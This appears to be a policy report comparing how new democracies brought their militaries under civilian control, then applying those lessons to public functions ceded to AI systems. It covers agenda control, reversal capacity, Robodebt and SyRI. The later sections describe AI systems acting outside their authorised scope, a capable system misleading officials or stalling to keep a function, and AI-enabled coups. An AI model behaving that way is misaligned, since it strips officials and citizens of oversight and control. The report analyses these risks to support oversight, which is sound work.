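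A weaker claim fits all four countries better. When each government took its most important step, the head of the armed forces was willing to go along with it. Portuguese and Chilean presidents had arranged this, but the AKP had not, because Özkök became chief of the general staff a few months before the party won its first election. The claim is nearly circular, since a general's acceptance of a reform is often the only evidence that he was willing to accept it. There is some separate evidence that Özkök was willing, because he negotiated over the draft in private before parliament saw it.

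Kuehn and Croissant's *Routes to Reform* (2023), which covers 66 democracies from 1974 to 2010, recommends reforming gradually, by trial and error. Sharan Grewal, a political scientist who reviewed the book in 2024, doubts that slowness is what helps. South Korea's president Kim Young-sam carried out sweeping purges as soon as he took office, and Grewal thinks that Spain and Chile also moved dramatically once they had an opening, Spain after the failed coup of 1981 and Chile after Pinochet's arrest in 1998. He suggests that a government should be ready to act whenever the chance comes, early or late. South Korea supports him better than Spain or Chile, because Spain's main law came nearly three years after the coup failed and Chilean senators spent four years negotiating theirs.

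### Who wanted the outside benefit

An outside anchor should deter coups most when officers themselves want the foreign benefit that politicians are trading reforms for, because officers decide whether to stage a coup. In Turkey, both politicians and officers wanted EU membership, although many officers had doubts about its terms. In Spain and Portugal, membership of the European Community was mostly the politicians' project. NATO came closer to officers' own interests, giving Portugal's army a new mission and Spain's army foreign contacts.

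NATO was a weak anchor, however, because it did not expel members after coups. Ecevit (2020), in *Democratic Transitions and the Military*, compares Spain and Turkey and notes that Turkey seemed to have the better start, with longer experience of competitive elections, NATO and dealings with the European Community. Yet Spain got its army under control much sooner. Long contact with democratic allies evidently does little to establish civilian control if a junta can expect to stay in the alliance.

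Chile avoided a coup without a comparable outside anchor, so an anchor is not necessary. Anchors may still have sped up reform in Spain and Turkey, but those countries differ from Chile in too many other ways to tell.

The Spanish and Portuguese governments gave nothing back to the officers after joining the European Community, and Erdoğan's governments kept taking rights from the military after the prospect of EU membership faded. Governments in all three countries had their own reasons, apart from membership, to want obedient officers. The prospect of membership seems to have mattered more for reforms that limited ministers themselves, though only Turkey shows this difference.

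### Which concessions ended

Spain's concessions were the easiest to end, because most of them went to individuals. Officers who entered the transitional reserve received full pay, but their status did not pass to successors, so the cost fell as they grew old. The pay rise was permanent, but it gave no general a veto. Turkey's delay in appointing a civilian secretary general ended after a year.

The 1976 pact protected Portugal's Council of the Revolution only for the first parliament, although abolishing it still required the votes of two thirds of the deputies. The officers' control of promotions up to colonel had no end date, but Pion-Berlin regards that sort of professional autonomy as harmless.

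Chile's bargain involved the largest concessions. The protected career rules, guaranteed budget and copper revenue belonged to the military as an institution, so they outlasted the officers who had obtained them.

The form of the concession may reflect how strong the civilians already were. The Chilean opposition could not choose freely because it was bargaining with a dictatorship that still held power, whereas González had a parliamentary majority and faced officers weakened by a failed coup. If civilian strength does explain the difference, a weak government that copied Spain's terms, paying people rather than protecting institutions, would not get Spain's results.

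### Argentina: trials, revolts and pardons

Argentina's officers had the weakest bargaining position of the officers in the four countries, yet some of them revolted four times in under four years. They had lost a war with Britain over the Falkland Islands in June 1982 and left office discredited. Battaglino (2025), in *Límites a la militarización de la política*, distinguishes this kind of exit from a negotiated one, in which officers leave government but keep the support of powerful groups in society. He finds that after a discredited exit, civilians tend to weaken the military by cutting its size and budget, putting officers on trial and creating civilian bodies to run defence.

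Alfonsín, who won the presidency in October 1983, intended to hold only a few trials. *Transitional Justice in Argentina and Chile* (Acuña, 2006) describes a secret exchange in which the military would name about thirty officers it was willing to convict, and the president would pardon them before his term ended in 1989. The military named only nine, all former members of the ruling juntas. Alfonsín had given the case to the armed forces' supreme council, which would not convict anyone. A civilian court took over, as opposition amendments allowed, and in 1985 it sentenced General Jorge Videla and Admiral Emilio Massera to life in prison.

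Alfonsín had told the army that the prosecutions would end there, but the judges recommended pursuing the evidence against other officers. About two thousand criminal complaints were pending by then against up to 650 defendants, and Human Rights Watch reports an estimate that a third of the defendants were still on active duty. In December 1986 Congress passed the Full Stop law, which gave prosecutors sixty days to bring new charges. That period included the courts' January holiday, but seven federal courts cancelled the holiday, and more than 300 officers, including over forty generals, faced charges when the deadline expired.

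At Easter 1987 Argentine commandos known as the *carapintadas*, for the face paint they wore, rebelled under Aldo Rico and demanded an amnesty. Large crowds supported the government, but neither ministers nor the army's chief of staff could make the army act against the rebels. In June Congress passed the Due Obedience law, which gave automatic immunity to everyone below the rank of colonel.

The trials threatened the military's freedom from prosecution, which, unlike control of the budget, mattered personally to captains and majors who commanded troops. These officers also could not know where the prosecutions would end, because the government had lost control of the courts. The trials caused the 1987 revolt, but the rebels wanted to change the government's policy and the army's leadership, and did not seize power.

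In the revolts of January and December 1988 and December 1990, the rebels now objected mainly to punishments that the army itself had imposed on them. Acuña finds that other officers lost sympathy once the quarrel no longer concerned the whole corps. In his summary, Alfonsín's successor, Carlos Menem, forgave past crimes and punished new disobedience. Menem pardoned 277 people in October 1989, including earlier rebels and officers accused of abuses. When the carapintadas rebelled again on 3 December 1990, the army crushed them, and 21 people died. Memoria Abierta's *Pardons* dates Menem's second set of pardons, which freed the junta leaders, to 29 December.

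It is debatable whether yielding worked. Three more revolts followed the Due Obedience law, so the rebels may have learned that rebellion got results. But the law also removed the grievance that most officers shared, and each later revolt left the rebels more isolated. The second effect seems to have been stronger in the end, but the victims lost a great deal, since all ten people convicted of human-rights abuses by the start of the 1990s went free. The concession was also partly temporary. In 1998 judges had Videla and Massera arrested for kidnapping children, a crime they ruled the pardons did not cover, and the armed forces did not react.

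### Egypt: a coup by the president's own appointee

Egyptian president Mohamed Morsi, a member of the Islamist Muslim Brotherhood, took control of military appointments before he tried to change much else about the armed forces. Less than a year later, the general he had appointed overthrew him.

The Supreme Council of the Armed Forces had governed Egypt since the fall of President Hosni Mubarak in February 2011. Shortly before Morsi took office in June 2012, it issued a declaration that gave the military control over new laws and the budget and exempted it from civilian oversight, according to MEED's *The 15 key moments leading to Mohamed Mursi's downfall*. On 12 August Morsi annulled the declaration and forced the defence minister, Mohamed Hussein Tantawi, and the army's chief of staff, Sami Anan, to retire. Two days later he gave both men state honours, and they became his advisers, according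 to the online magazine Jadaliyya. He replaced Tantawi with the head of military intelligence, Abdel Fattah al-Sisi.

The officers soon recovered much of what they had lost. The constitution adopted that December required the defence minister to be an officer. It also created a National Defence Council, which included several senior officers and was responsible for the military budget, according to Omneya Makhlouf's comparison of Egypt's constitutions in *Egypt Today*. Military courts could still try civilians for crimes that "harm the Armed Forces".

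Ashour (2015), in *Collusion to Crackdown*, writes that the generals wanted to protect their businesses, their veto over high politics and their legal immunity. He argues that a threat to their interests cannot fully explain the coup, because they had benefited considerably from the transition. Other causes he gives include the repressive methods in which the armed institutions trained their men, hardline factions encouraged by public hostility to the Brotherhood, and the officers' sense of superiority over civilians.

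Sisi's idea of his job also mattered. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Playing with Fire* (2014) reports that he considered himself responsible for national security, in which he included foreign policy and relations between political groups. By spring 2013 Morsi had failed to open serious talks with his opponents and had alienated his Islamist allies in the Nour Party. The energy newsletter MEES reports that Sisi warned on 24 June that the army might intervene, that after mass protests he gave the politicians 48 hours to settle their dispute, and that the army arrested Morsi on 3 July.

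The coup therefore seems to have followed mainly from the army's claim to oversee elected governments and from an unusually favourable moment, when protests gave Sisi civilian allies and made success more likely. Officers may also have doubted that their new privileges would last, since Morsi had cancelled the previous set overnight in August 2012. But if that fear had been decisive, that would have been a more natural time to strike.

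Egypt's officers also badly wanted a foreign benefit, American military aid, which Ashour puts at $74.65 billion between 1948 and 2014. Washington withheld part of the aid after the coup but did not end it, and in 2015 Ashour was arguing against resuming it in full. An anchor needs a credible threat of loss, and the threat to this aid had little credibility. The officers' privileges grew after the coup. Carnegie Endowment's *Comparing Egypt's Constitutions* describes a new article that required the Supreme Council to approve the defence minister for two full presidential terms.

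### Myanmar: a coup by officers with a legal veto

Myanmar's officers staged a coup in 2021 even though nobody could lawfully remove their main powers without their consent. The 2008 constitution, which a military government wrote, reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for officers and required more than three quarters of the votes for important amendments. The commander-in-chief also chose the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs. Aung San Suu Kyi's National League for Democracy won the 2015 election and had to govern alongside the army.

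At the end of 2018 the NLD moved the department that ran local administration out of the home ministry, a real loss for the officers. In 2019 it set up a parliamentary committee on constitutional change, and it then proposed shrinking the officers' bloc in parliament in stages to 5 per cent of the seats. The officers blocked the plan in March 2020. In the November 2020 election the NLD won 396 of 476 contested seats and the army's allied party won 33. General Min Aung Hlaing, the commander-in-chief, alleged fraud, and the election commission rejected the claim. The army took power on 1 February 2021, the day the new parliament was due to meet.

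The election left the officers' veto as secure as before but ended their hope of running the government through parliament. They held 166 of its 664 seats, so their allies needed 167 more to choose the president and fell 134 short. Min Aung Hlaing was also due to retire that July, and many observers thought he wanted the presidency. These facts explain the coup's timing better than the amendment campaign, which had already failed. The campaign may have persuaded officers that the NLD would never accept their role, but little is known about their private discussions.

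Chile's officers had similar protection and did not use force. One difference is that Chile's right-wing parties won 16 of the 38 elected Senate seats in 1989, so officers had civilian allies who could defend their interests through ordinary politics. Myanmar's army-backed party won 7 per cent of the contested seats. Two countries are too few to establish a pattern, but the contrast suggests that a veto may protect officers' interests less well than civilian allies who can win elections.

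Brazil in 1889 comes closer than Egypt or Myanmar to a clean example of a preventive coup in defence of a prerogative. Battaglino recounts that the monarchy had cut the army from 100,000 men in 1870 to 13,000, then tried to strengthen the National Guard and the police as a counterweight. Officers came to believe that the emperor would dissolve the army. After a rumour that he was about to arrest Marshal Deodoro da Fonseca, the marshal led his troops to the war ministry and ended the monarchy. Officers had other grievances, including orders to hunt runaway slaves, but the emperor's late attempt to protect himself with rival forces seems to have hastened the coup.

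### Three theories and what they predict

Felipe Agüero's *Soldiers, Civilians, and Democracy* (1995) emphasises the military's position during the transition, much as Linz and Stepan do. On this theory, civilians should have gained control slowly in Chile and Turkey, sooner in Spain and Argentina, and with great difficulty in Egypt and Myanmar, which is roughly what happened. Portugal is again the exception, because the officers who led its transition lost their reserved domain within six years.

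The theory is less useful for explaining when change comes. Ecevit defends a strong version, in which the balance between officers and civilians during a transition sets a pattern that becomes harder to change once the new system is in place. His study ends with the early years of democracy, so it does not cover the Turkish reforms that began in 2001 under a constitution the generals had commissioned. Agüero himself left room for later action, writing in a paper on South America that officers' expectations would also depend on the coherence and initiative of civilian policy.

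Wendy Hunter gives politicians the larger role. She argues in her work on Brazil, which Ecevit cites as a challenge to his own view, that civilians can loosen inherited restrictions through strategic calculation. Politicians need votes and money for their supporters, and military privileges compete with both, so she expects elected governments to gradually erode those privileges even where officers began strong. The theory also implies that ministers will neglect subjects that win no votes. Chile fits both predictions. Its governments let the military's share of the budget shrink, the right dropped Pinochet when he became an electoral burden, and civilians still leave the military academies largely to officers. *Routes to Reform* finds a similar pattern across 66 democracies, where civilian control came more slowly in defence, internal security and military organisation than in elections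 and general policy.

Electoral incentives can also lead politicians to back a coup. Ashour observes that election losers are usually among the supporters of coups against elected governments. Many of Morsi's opponents saw no prospect of beating the Brotherhood at the polls and welcomed the army. Hunter's mechanism depends on politicians who expect another election and think they might win it.

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington proposed that civilians let officers run their own profession in return for officers staying out of politics. He called this objective control, as opposed to subjective control, which subordinates the military to particular civilian groups. Hunter describes objective control as buying off the military with equipment and professional status. The theory implies that governments will meet more resistance if they interfere in promotions, schooling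 and other professional matters, and will be obeyed if they don't.

Menem's Argentina partly supports Huntington's theory. Hunter finds that Menem gained a high degree of authority over the armed forces while allowing their leaders more freedom in strictly professional matters. Spain counts against the theory, because Serra took control of promotions, schools and courts and the army still obeyed. Egypt and Myanmar are stronger evidence against it, since their officers had nearly complete control of their profession and seized power anyway. Huntington's defenders can fairly reply that armies with businesses and internal security duties are not professional in his sense, and Hunter also thinks civilian control is hard to sustain when armed forces focus mainly on internal conflict. But then a government must remove some of the military's roles before it can offer Huntington's bargain, and his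 theory does not explain how.

Agüero's theory best explains where governments started, and Hunter's explains why they kept going where elections continued. Huntington's is the least reliable of the three, but it helps a minister decide what can safely be left alone, such as Portugal's promotions up to colonel.

### What seven cases can and cannot show

Seven cases are enough to disprove a claim that a condition is always necessary or always sufficient. Chile avoided a coup without an outside anchor, so an anchor is not always necessary. Turkey removed the military's legal powers before its government controlled appointments, so control of appointments does not always have to come first. Egypt's president controlled the top military appointment, but the man he chose removed him from office, so that control is not always sufficient. These findings depend on the facts of each case being right,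 regardless of how the countries were selected.

The cases cannot show how much any factor changes the odds. Spain differed from Egypt in wealth, party system, foreign ties and the length of its transition, and comparing the two cannot separate the effects of these differences. This report includes the four main cases because they succeeded, and Argentina, Egypt and Myanmar because their conflicts became famous. Governments that never dared to challenge a military prerogative left little record. The cases also influenced one another. For example, Chilean officers resisted a 1997 bill because it looked like Spain's reform.

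Larger studies help only a little. *Conditions of civilian control in new democracies* (2017) searched for combinations of causes across 28 countries and found that no single factor was necessary for success or failure, while several combinations were sufficient. Portugal and Spain illustrate this. *Civilian Control of the Military in Portugal and Spain* (Olivas Osuna, 2012) finds that the two countries used considerably different instruments, which converged only later.

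*Routes to Reform* tested eleven factors statistically and found significant effects for only two, the strength of civil society and economic development. International support and the military's control over the transition had no significant effect, which counts against explanations that credit the EU and against Agüero's. Kuehn and Croissant did not measure the governments' strategies in that analysis, so it cannot show whether the order of steps or the form of bargaining matters. Grewal adds that they left out democracies that lasted only a year or two, which excludes any as brief as Egypt's. Because coups tend to come early, the most dangerous armies may be missing from the data.

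The findings also depend on which outcome is studied. Kuehn and Croissant also studied eighteen democracies that broke down, some of them ended by elected leaders. The armies that helped to end democracy tended to be under firmer civilian control than those that stood by. Armies with some control over internal security were also more likely to take part.

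## Where functions ceded to AI systems resemble military domains and where they do not

A ceded function is a public task in which an AI system makes the decisions in practice, regardless of who has the legal authority to make them. As in a reserved domain, elected officials have formal authority but do not settle the outcome. However, a reserved domain depends on a threat, while a function can pass to an AI system without a threat or an agreement to hand it over.

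### How officials cede a function without deciding to

The process may begin with software that finds the relevant documents in a case file. Later versions summarise the documents and then draft a decision for an official to sign. Because the drafts save time, the agency gives each official more cases and stops replacing people who leave. Each step is an ordinary choice about purchasing or staffing, and nobody signs an order handing over the decision.

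*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) treats delegation as a principal-agent problem, in which someone who delegates a task cannot fully check whoever does it. It distinguishes the right to decide from the practical capacity to govern, which depends on controlling information and options. That capacity can move to whoever prepares the decisions without any change in who has the right to decide.

Niu's model for this is imperial China. After the Hongwu emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380, Ming emperors could not handle all the documents they received, so secretaries attached a slip with a proposed reply to each one. Only the emperor could approve a reply, but rejecting one meant working out the answer himself, so he usually approved. Under the earlier Tang dynasty, the eunuchs who carried military documents gained the power to hurry some and delay others. In the Qin court, the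 minister Zhao Gao presented a deer, called it a horse, and later punished the officials who had said it was a deer.

AI systems can combine these effects. Many search a collection of documents and pass only the closest matches to a language model, so the official never sees the rest. The model then writes a fluent draft, which takes less effort to approve than to replace. Developers also train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Niu cites research finding that such models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong.

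The workload makes checking harder still. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official has to close 60 files in an eight-hour day, or eight minutes each. If comparing a draft with the original records takes 40 minutes, checking five files leaves about five minutes for each of the other 55. The official may refuse any draft but has no time to find out which ones to refuse. Fear of blame also encourages officials to approve drafts, because an official who wrongly overrides the system has to explain why, while one who signs a bad draft can point to the system's good record. Greater accuracy does not solve this, since people check less when a system seldom fails.

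Some military domains worked much the same way. Portugal's Council of the Revolution, for instance, mostly ratified what the services had prepared. But as Niu points out, officials usually rely on AI systems willingly, because they expect the systems to make work more efficient.

Niu also tests whether AI failures become less visible as governments become more digital. For ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, Niu compares a United Nations index of online public services with entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. A 0.1 rise in a country's index, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a drop of about ten percentage points in the chance that the database recorded any incident there the following year.

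This evidence is thin. The estimate falls short of conventional statistical significance, and a second version that reaches it relies on only six countries. The United Nations publishes the index every two years, so the 80 yearly observations contain less information than 80 independent ones would. The index also measures online services in general, not the use of AI. Niu calls the exercise a plausibility probe and accepts that capable governments may make fewer mistakes, but replies that automated welfare systems in Australia and the Netherlands, both highly digital states, did harm for a long time before the harm became a public scandal.

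If an agency's officials approve 99 per cent of an AI system's drafts, the system may be excellent or the officials may have stopped deciding, and the approval rate cannot show which. Stepan found the same ambiguity in quiet armies. Niu's most useful proposal is to make the system record the documents it found but excluded, with the reasons, so that a reviewer can look for patterns. Niu also wants a written counter-argument to accompany each important draft.

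### Why a state might not want the function back

A government that notices it has ceded a function may have little reason to reclaim it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve people partly because people vote, and partly because states need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight. It suggests that the second reason may matter more, although it is harder to notice because every state so far has needed its people. The paper cites the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers towards more responsive institutions. States that rely on oil income need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

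AI could reduce several of these needs at once. If AI systems did most of the work, taxes would come mainly from the profits of the companies that owned them. If AI systems also staffed the police and the courts, the state would need fewer people willing to carry out its orders. Such a state could become independent of its citizens. Chile's armed forces had a small version of this independence because they received copper revenue automatically.

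This account does not require any AI system to seek power. States adopt AI because rival states do, because it costs less than staff, and because AI systems under proper control, unlike human officials, "do not form independent power bases". The last reason would appeal to any government that has feared its own officers.

Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that institutions check each other, so that the state could restrain companies and voters could restrain the state. They reply that companies can also influence the state and voters, as tobacco companies did when they used their money to shape laws and public attitudes. A remedy for one weakness can also create another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays an income to people who have lost their jobs, those people are safer from poverty, but they depend on the state's payments and the state no longer needs their taxes.

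Norway is one exception to the comparison with oil states. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the state's dependence on its people that helped create them. But Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, so its history does not show what would happen in a state that needed almost none of them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that in scenarios of this kind every feedback loop makes the loss of control worse, as though nobody would notice and organise against it. He expects strikes, political movements and open conflict, with countries diverging because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions. Kulveit and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that countries and companies that hold back may lose ground to those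 that do not, and that a state with advanced surveillance may be able to stop protests before they grow.

Jedlička seems right that nobody has shown that the process Kulveit and colleagues describe would be global and permanent, as they claim. His historical examples are less convincing. He cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but concedes that such revolts often had only a short-lived direct impact. Resistance may also be the wrong remedy once a government has ceded a function, because even if protesters force a minister to switch off a system, they cannot supply the trained staff to do its work.

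### RAND's model of lost agency

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose a way to measure how far people have lost control of decisions. Their model, built at the research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle an outcome if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end that power.

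In the model, people can lose agency in three ways. In disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the groups that make decisions. In agenda control, an AI system shapes which options the people deciding get to consider. The table applies these to a hypothetical licensing board that approves applications by majority vote.

| Board | Minimal coalitions that can approve | Who is in each |
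|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | Three people |
| Disenfranchisement: three people, after two posts disappear | 3 | Two people |
| AI enfranchisement: three people and two AI systems | 10 | Three members; only one of the ten coalitions is entirely human |
| Agenda control: five people, but an AI system first screens the applications | 10 | Three people and the AI system |

In the last row, the people keep all their votes, but the AI system can reject any application alone because the board cannot approve an application it never sees. An observer who looked only at the voting would notice no change. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this route the most subtle because people do not know about the options they are missing.

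Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also identify a terminal state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. In that state, the same members of the licensing board would settle every case, and nobody else's view could change a result. Taken literally, this definition would also fit a junta, since it does not require the members to be AI systems. An analyst therefore has to look at who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions remain.

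Boudreaux relies on three practical reasons to argue that the terminal state is permanent, because the mathematics alone does not make it so. AI systems in control would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take it, and removing systems from many organisations would be costly and complex. Only the first requires systems much more capable than today's, and the other two could already apply to a benefits office.

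Social choice theory assumes that decisions are made by identifiable members who prefer some options to others. An AI system's output may instead reflect settings that its supplier chose, in which case the supplier is the real member of the coalition. The analyst also has to identify everything that affects the result, which is difficult when the influence comes from how a search ranks documents. Finally, counting who could decide does not show whether they had time to do so, since the official with 60 files is formally decisive in all of them.

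Boudreaux's warning signs partly fill that last gap. He would look at how often people override a recommendation, how much time they have, and how many kinds of decisions one system covers. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess these effects for new AI models. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as military operations and critical infrastructure.

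### Reversal capacity

Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if needed. This reversal capacity consists of the staff, knowledge, records and legal power a government needs to perform a ceded function again without the AI system. Moon and Boudreaux mention human expertise, institutional knowledge and the means to deliberate. A government would also need case records that its staff could use, and a contract entitling it to get them from the supplier. A simple measure would be how many cases the present staff could decide in a week without the system, and how long it would take to train enough people to decide the rest.

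A government's ability to take a function back may shrink even before an AI system takes it over. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for work that they think AI will soon do, and employers to stop paying for the training. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a related problem. In the model, good decisions need both knowledge of the particular case and general knowledge that a community shares. People add to the shared knowledge when they learn things for themselves, and AI gives them less reason to. Moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in the model, but with very accurate AI agents the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit, according to the Stone Center's summary, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026). This is a theoretical result from a working paper, and it does not show that any government has reached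 that point.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests that institutions might not rebuild lost expertise because rebuilding takes years of steady funding and has to compete with current crises and with AI systems that already do the work. This is plausible for any office with a tight budget. The paper also estimates that the loss would become irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with common safeguards, but these figures come from a simulation and are not evidence about real governments.

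Waiting often helped civilian governments regain control from officers, because generals retire. When a government has ceded a function to an AI system, waiting makes the function harder to take back, because the officials who remember how to do the work retire.

### Who would resist withdrawal

Several parties could oppose a government that wanted to take a function back, and the AI system may be the least significant opponent at present.

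| | What withdrawal would cost | How resistance might look |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Nothing, as far as anyone knows | None from software that sorts claims or drafts letters; a more capable system might mislead officials or stall |
| Supplier | Revenue and a prominent customer | Lobbying, lawsuits, slow handover of records |
| Agency that saved money | Its savings, and perhaps its reputation | Delay, warnings about backlogs |
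| Public | Speed and convenience | Complaints and votes |

Suppliers have much less to fear from failure than officers do. A supplier that lobbies against withdrawal and fails loses little more than what it spent trying, so L in the rule for when officers intervene is close to zero for suppliers. Even a small chance of success can then make resistance worthwhile, so suppliers will probably fight withdrawals far more often than officers attempt coups. But a supplier usually wants to keep a contract rather than replace the government.

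The agency's resistance may be harder to overcome, because it has already spent the savings from using AI. It would have to ask for money to hire people for work that its budget already shows as costing less. Chilean governments face a similar problem with the soldiers they have sent to control borders. People who now receive a permit within an hour may also object to waiting weeks for a human official.

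Jedlička imagines these interests combining into an "AI-loyalist" bloc of AI companies, their employees, and the service firms and infrastructure providers that depend on them. He expects people who have lost work or independence to form an opposing bloc. This is speculation, but an AI-loyalist bloc would resemble Chile's right-wing parties, which could block military reform in Congress without help from troops.

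### Officers and AI systems compared

Officers share academies, courts, pay scales and a belief that politicians may threaten all of these. Copies of one AI model in twenty agencies share their training, so they tend to make similar errors. They could all make the same wrong decision on the same day, but shared training does not give them a common interest in keeping the work.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, based on what the systems do and without attributing personhood to them. The idea suits ceded functions because an AI system can determine outcomes whether or not it has interests. But it gives no reason to expect today's systems to defend their position as military officers would.

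A more capable system might organise to keep a public function if it pursued a goal over a long period and keeping the function helped. Researchers disagree about how likely that is. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which AI agents acted outside their authorised scope. Exceeding an instruction is different from organising to keep a function, but a government should not assume that a system will always stop when told to.

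Unlike an army, a system that drafts benefit decisions has no weapons. Its supplier may be able to put serious pressure on a government by interrupting a service that people rely on, but the government can respond through contracts and courts.

Military AI is different because the danger could come from obedience. The coups of 1981 in Spain and 2016 in Turkey failed partly because other commanders refused to join. Kulveit and colleagues note that soldiers and police can refuse orders, and that automation would weaken this limit on a government. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes how a head of state could press for military AI systems that put his or her commands ahead of the law. Whoever controlled such systems would not have to convince hundreds of officers that the coup had already succeeded, so that person's chance of success, p in the rule for when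 officers intervene, would rise. This depends on armies handing much more of their fighting to AI systems than they have so far.

**Fear of punishment.** Officers in Argentina revolted because they feared trial. Today's AI systems pose no comparable problem, since switching one off creates no grievance and threatening one with punishment has no clear meaning. But the people who signed its decisions do have reason to fear blame. Niu draws on the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails. Withdrawing a system may invite appeals against thousands of earlier decisions, so the officials responsible may resist an inquiry for much the same reason officers resist trials.

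**Careers.** Spain could offer its officers higher pay and early retirement, but an AI system has no pension or promotion to protect. Staff at the agency and the supplier do have careers to protect, and some may have built theirs on introducing the system. A government can reward them for helping with the handover, or at least make sure they do not suffer for it.

Civilians in Portugal and Turkey gained from divisions among officers. A government could use one AI system to check another, but two systems that learned from similar data may make the same mistakes. It could also turn to a rival supplier, which would willingly help a minister remove a competitor's system but would then want the contract, so the function would still be ceded to AI.

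## How governments have taken functions back from automated systems

Governments have withdrawn dozens of automated systems. Two of the best-known cases, in Australia and the Netherlands, involved welfare systems and ended with court rulings. In 2026 the United States Defense Department, on its leaders' orders, removed a current AI model from its networks and replaced it with competing models.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

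From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used a computer program to calculate welfare debts under a scheme known as Robodebt. The scheme was meant to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, the country's financial regulator.

The program compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their tax records. Benefits depend on fortnightly income, but the tax records gave totals for longer periods, so the program averaged each total across the fortnights it covered. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The program would treat her as if she had failed to report A$1,000 for every fortnight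 on benefits, and the department would ask her for repayment.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry, found that the scheme was drawing heavy criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept it for almost three more years. Appeal tribunals rejected income averaging many times, as Community Legal Centres Australia points out, but each decision settled only one person's debt. The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored advice questioning the scheme's legality (The New Daily, 2023).

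The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and that November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced the affected debts to zero. By then the department had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The department collected A$750 million of that from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily.

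The scheme was part of a package meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years. Money magazine lists A$971 million in costs to government agencies, a A$1.2 billion settlement, A$112 million in compensation and A$30 million for the inquiry. These figures probably overlap, and much of the settlement was money the government had no right to. But the agencies' costs alone came to about two thirds of the planned savings. More than half of those compensated got less than A$300.

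The scheme continued because the department expected savings and because ending it would have required the officials who had approved it to admit that it was unlawful, not because of anything in the software. Its victims, mostly people with little money, had to challenge their debts one at a time until the court case and the class action.

The royal commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in his statement on the report. The commission recommended a legal framework for automated debt collection and a statutory body to audit automated decisions, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). It did not ask the government to give up automation.

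### The Dutch court ruling on SyRI

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a Dutch system for finding people who might be committing benefit, allowance or tax fraud. The social affairs ministry devised it in 2014, and four local authorities used it to draw up lists of suspects, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020).

Dutch legislation authorised SyRI, so its opponents needed a higher law to challenge it. Dutch judges can test acts of parliament against treaties that bind everyone, but not against the national constitution. Civil-society groups sued the state in 2018. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life in article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The judges thought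 the rules made the system too hard for outsiders to understand or check.

A treaty signed decades earlier therefore served part of the same purpose as EU conditions in Turkey, by giving people inside the country a standard that the government had accepted and could not easily change. But the treaty offered no reward, and it had an effect only because someone sued.

Withdrawing SyRI seems to have been easy because officials lost only a source of leads. The system suggested whom to investigate, but officials already had to find out for themselves whether those people had done anything wrong.

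### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Robodebt and SyRI became famous, so they may not be typical. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a report from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, examines why public bodies gave up automated systems. It covers 61 cancelled projects in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe, including fraud detection, risk scores for individuals and families, predictive policing and tools for rating staff performance.

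Before the study was finished, the researchers wrote in The MJ that the reasons for cancelling systems varied and overlapped. A lawsuit, press criticism and poor results might all have helped end the same system, so the counts for each cause would add up to more than the number of systems and would not show which cause was decisive.

They also found that some agencies had dropped a system because it was less useful than expected. In such cases nobody has to force the agency, and its staff may be glad to lose the system. Better AI would make such withdrawals rarer, because agencies seldom give up systems that work.

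The study includes only systems that public bodies paused or cancelled, so it cannot show how often attempts to withdraw a system succeed. It leaves out agencies that wanted to withdraw a system and found that they could not, much as the military cases leave out governments that never dared to challenge an officer's prerogative.

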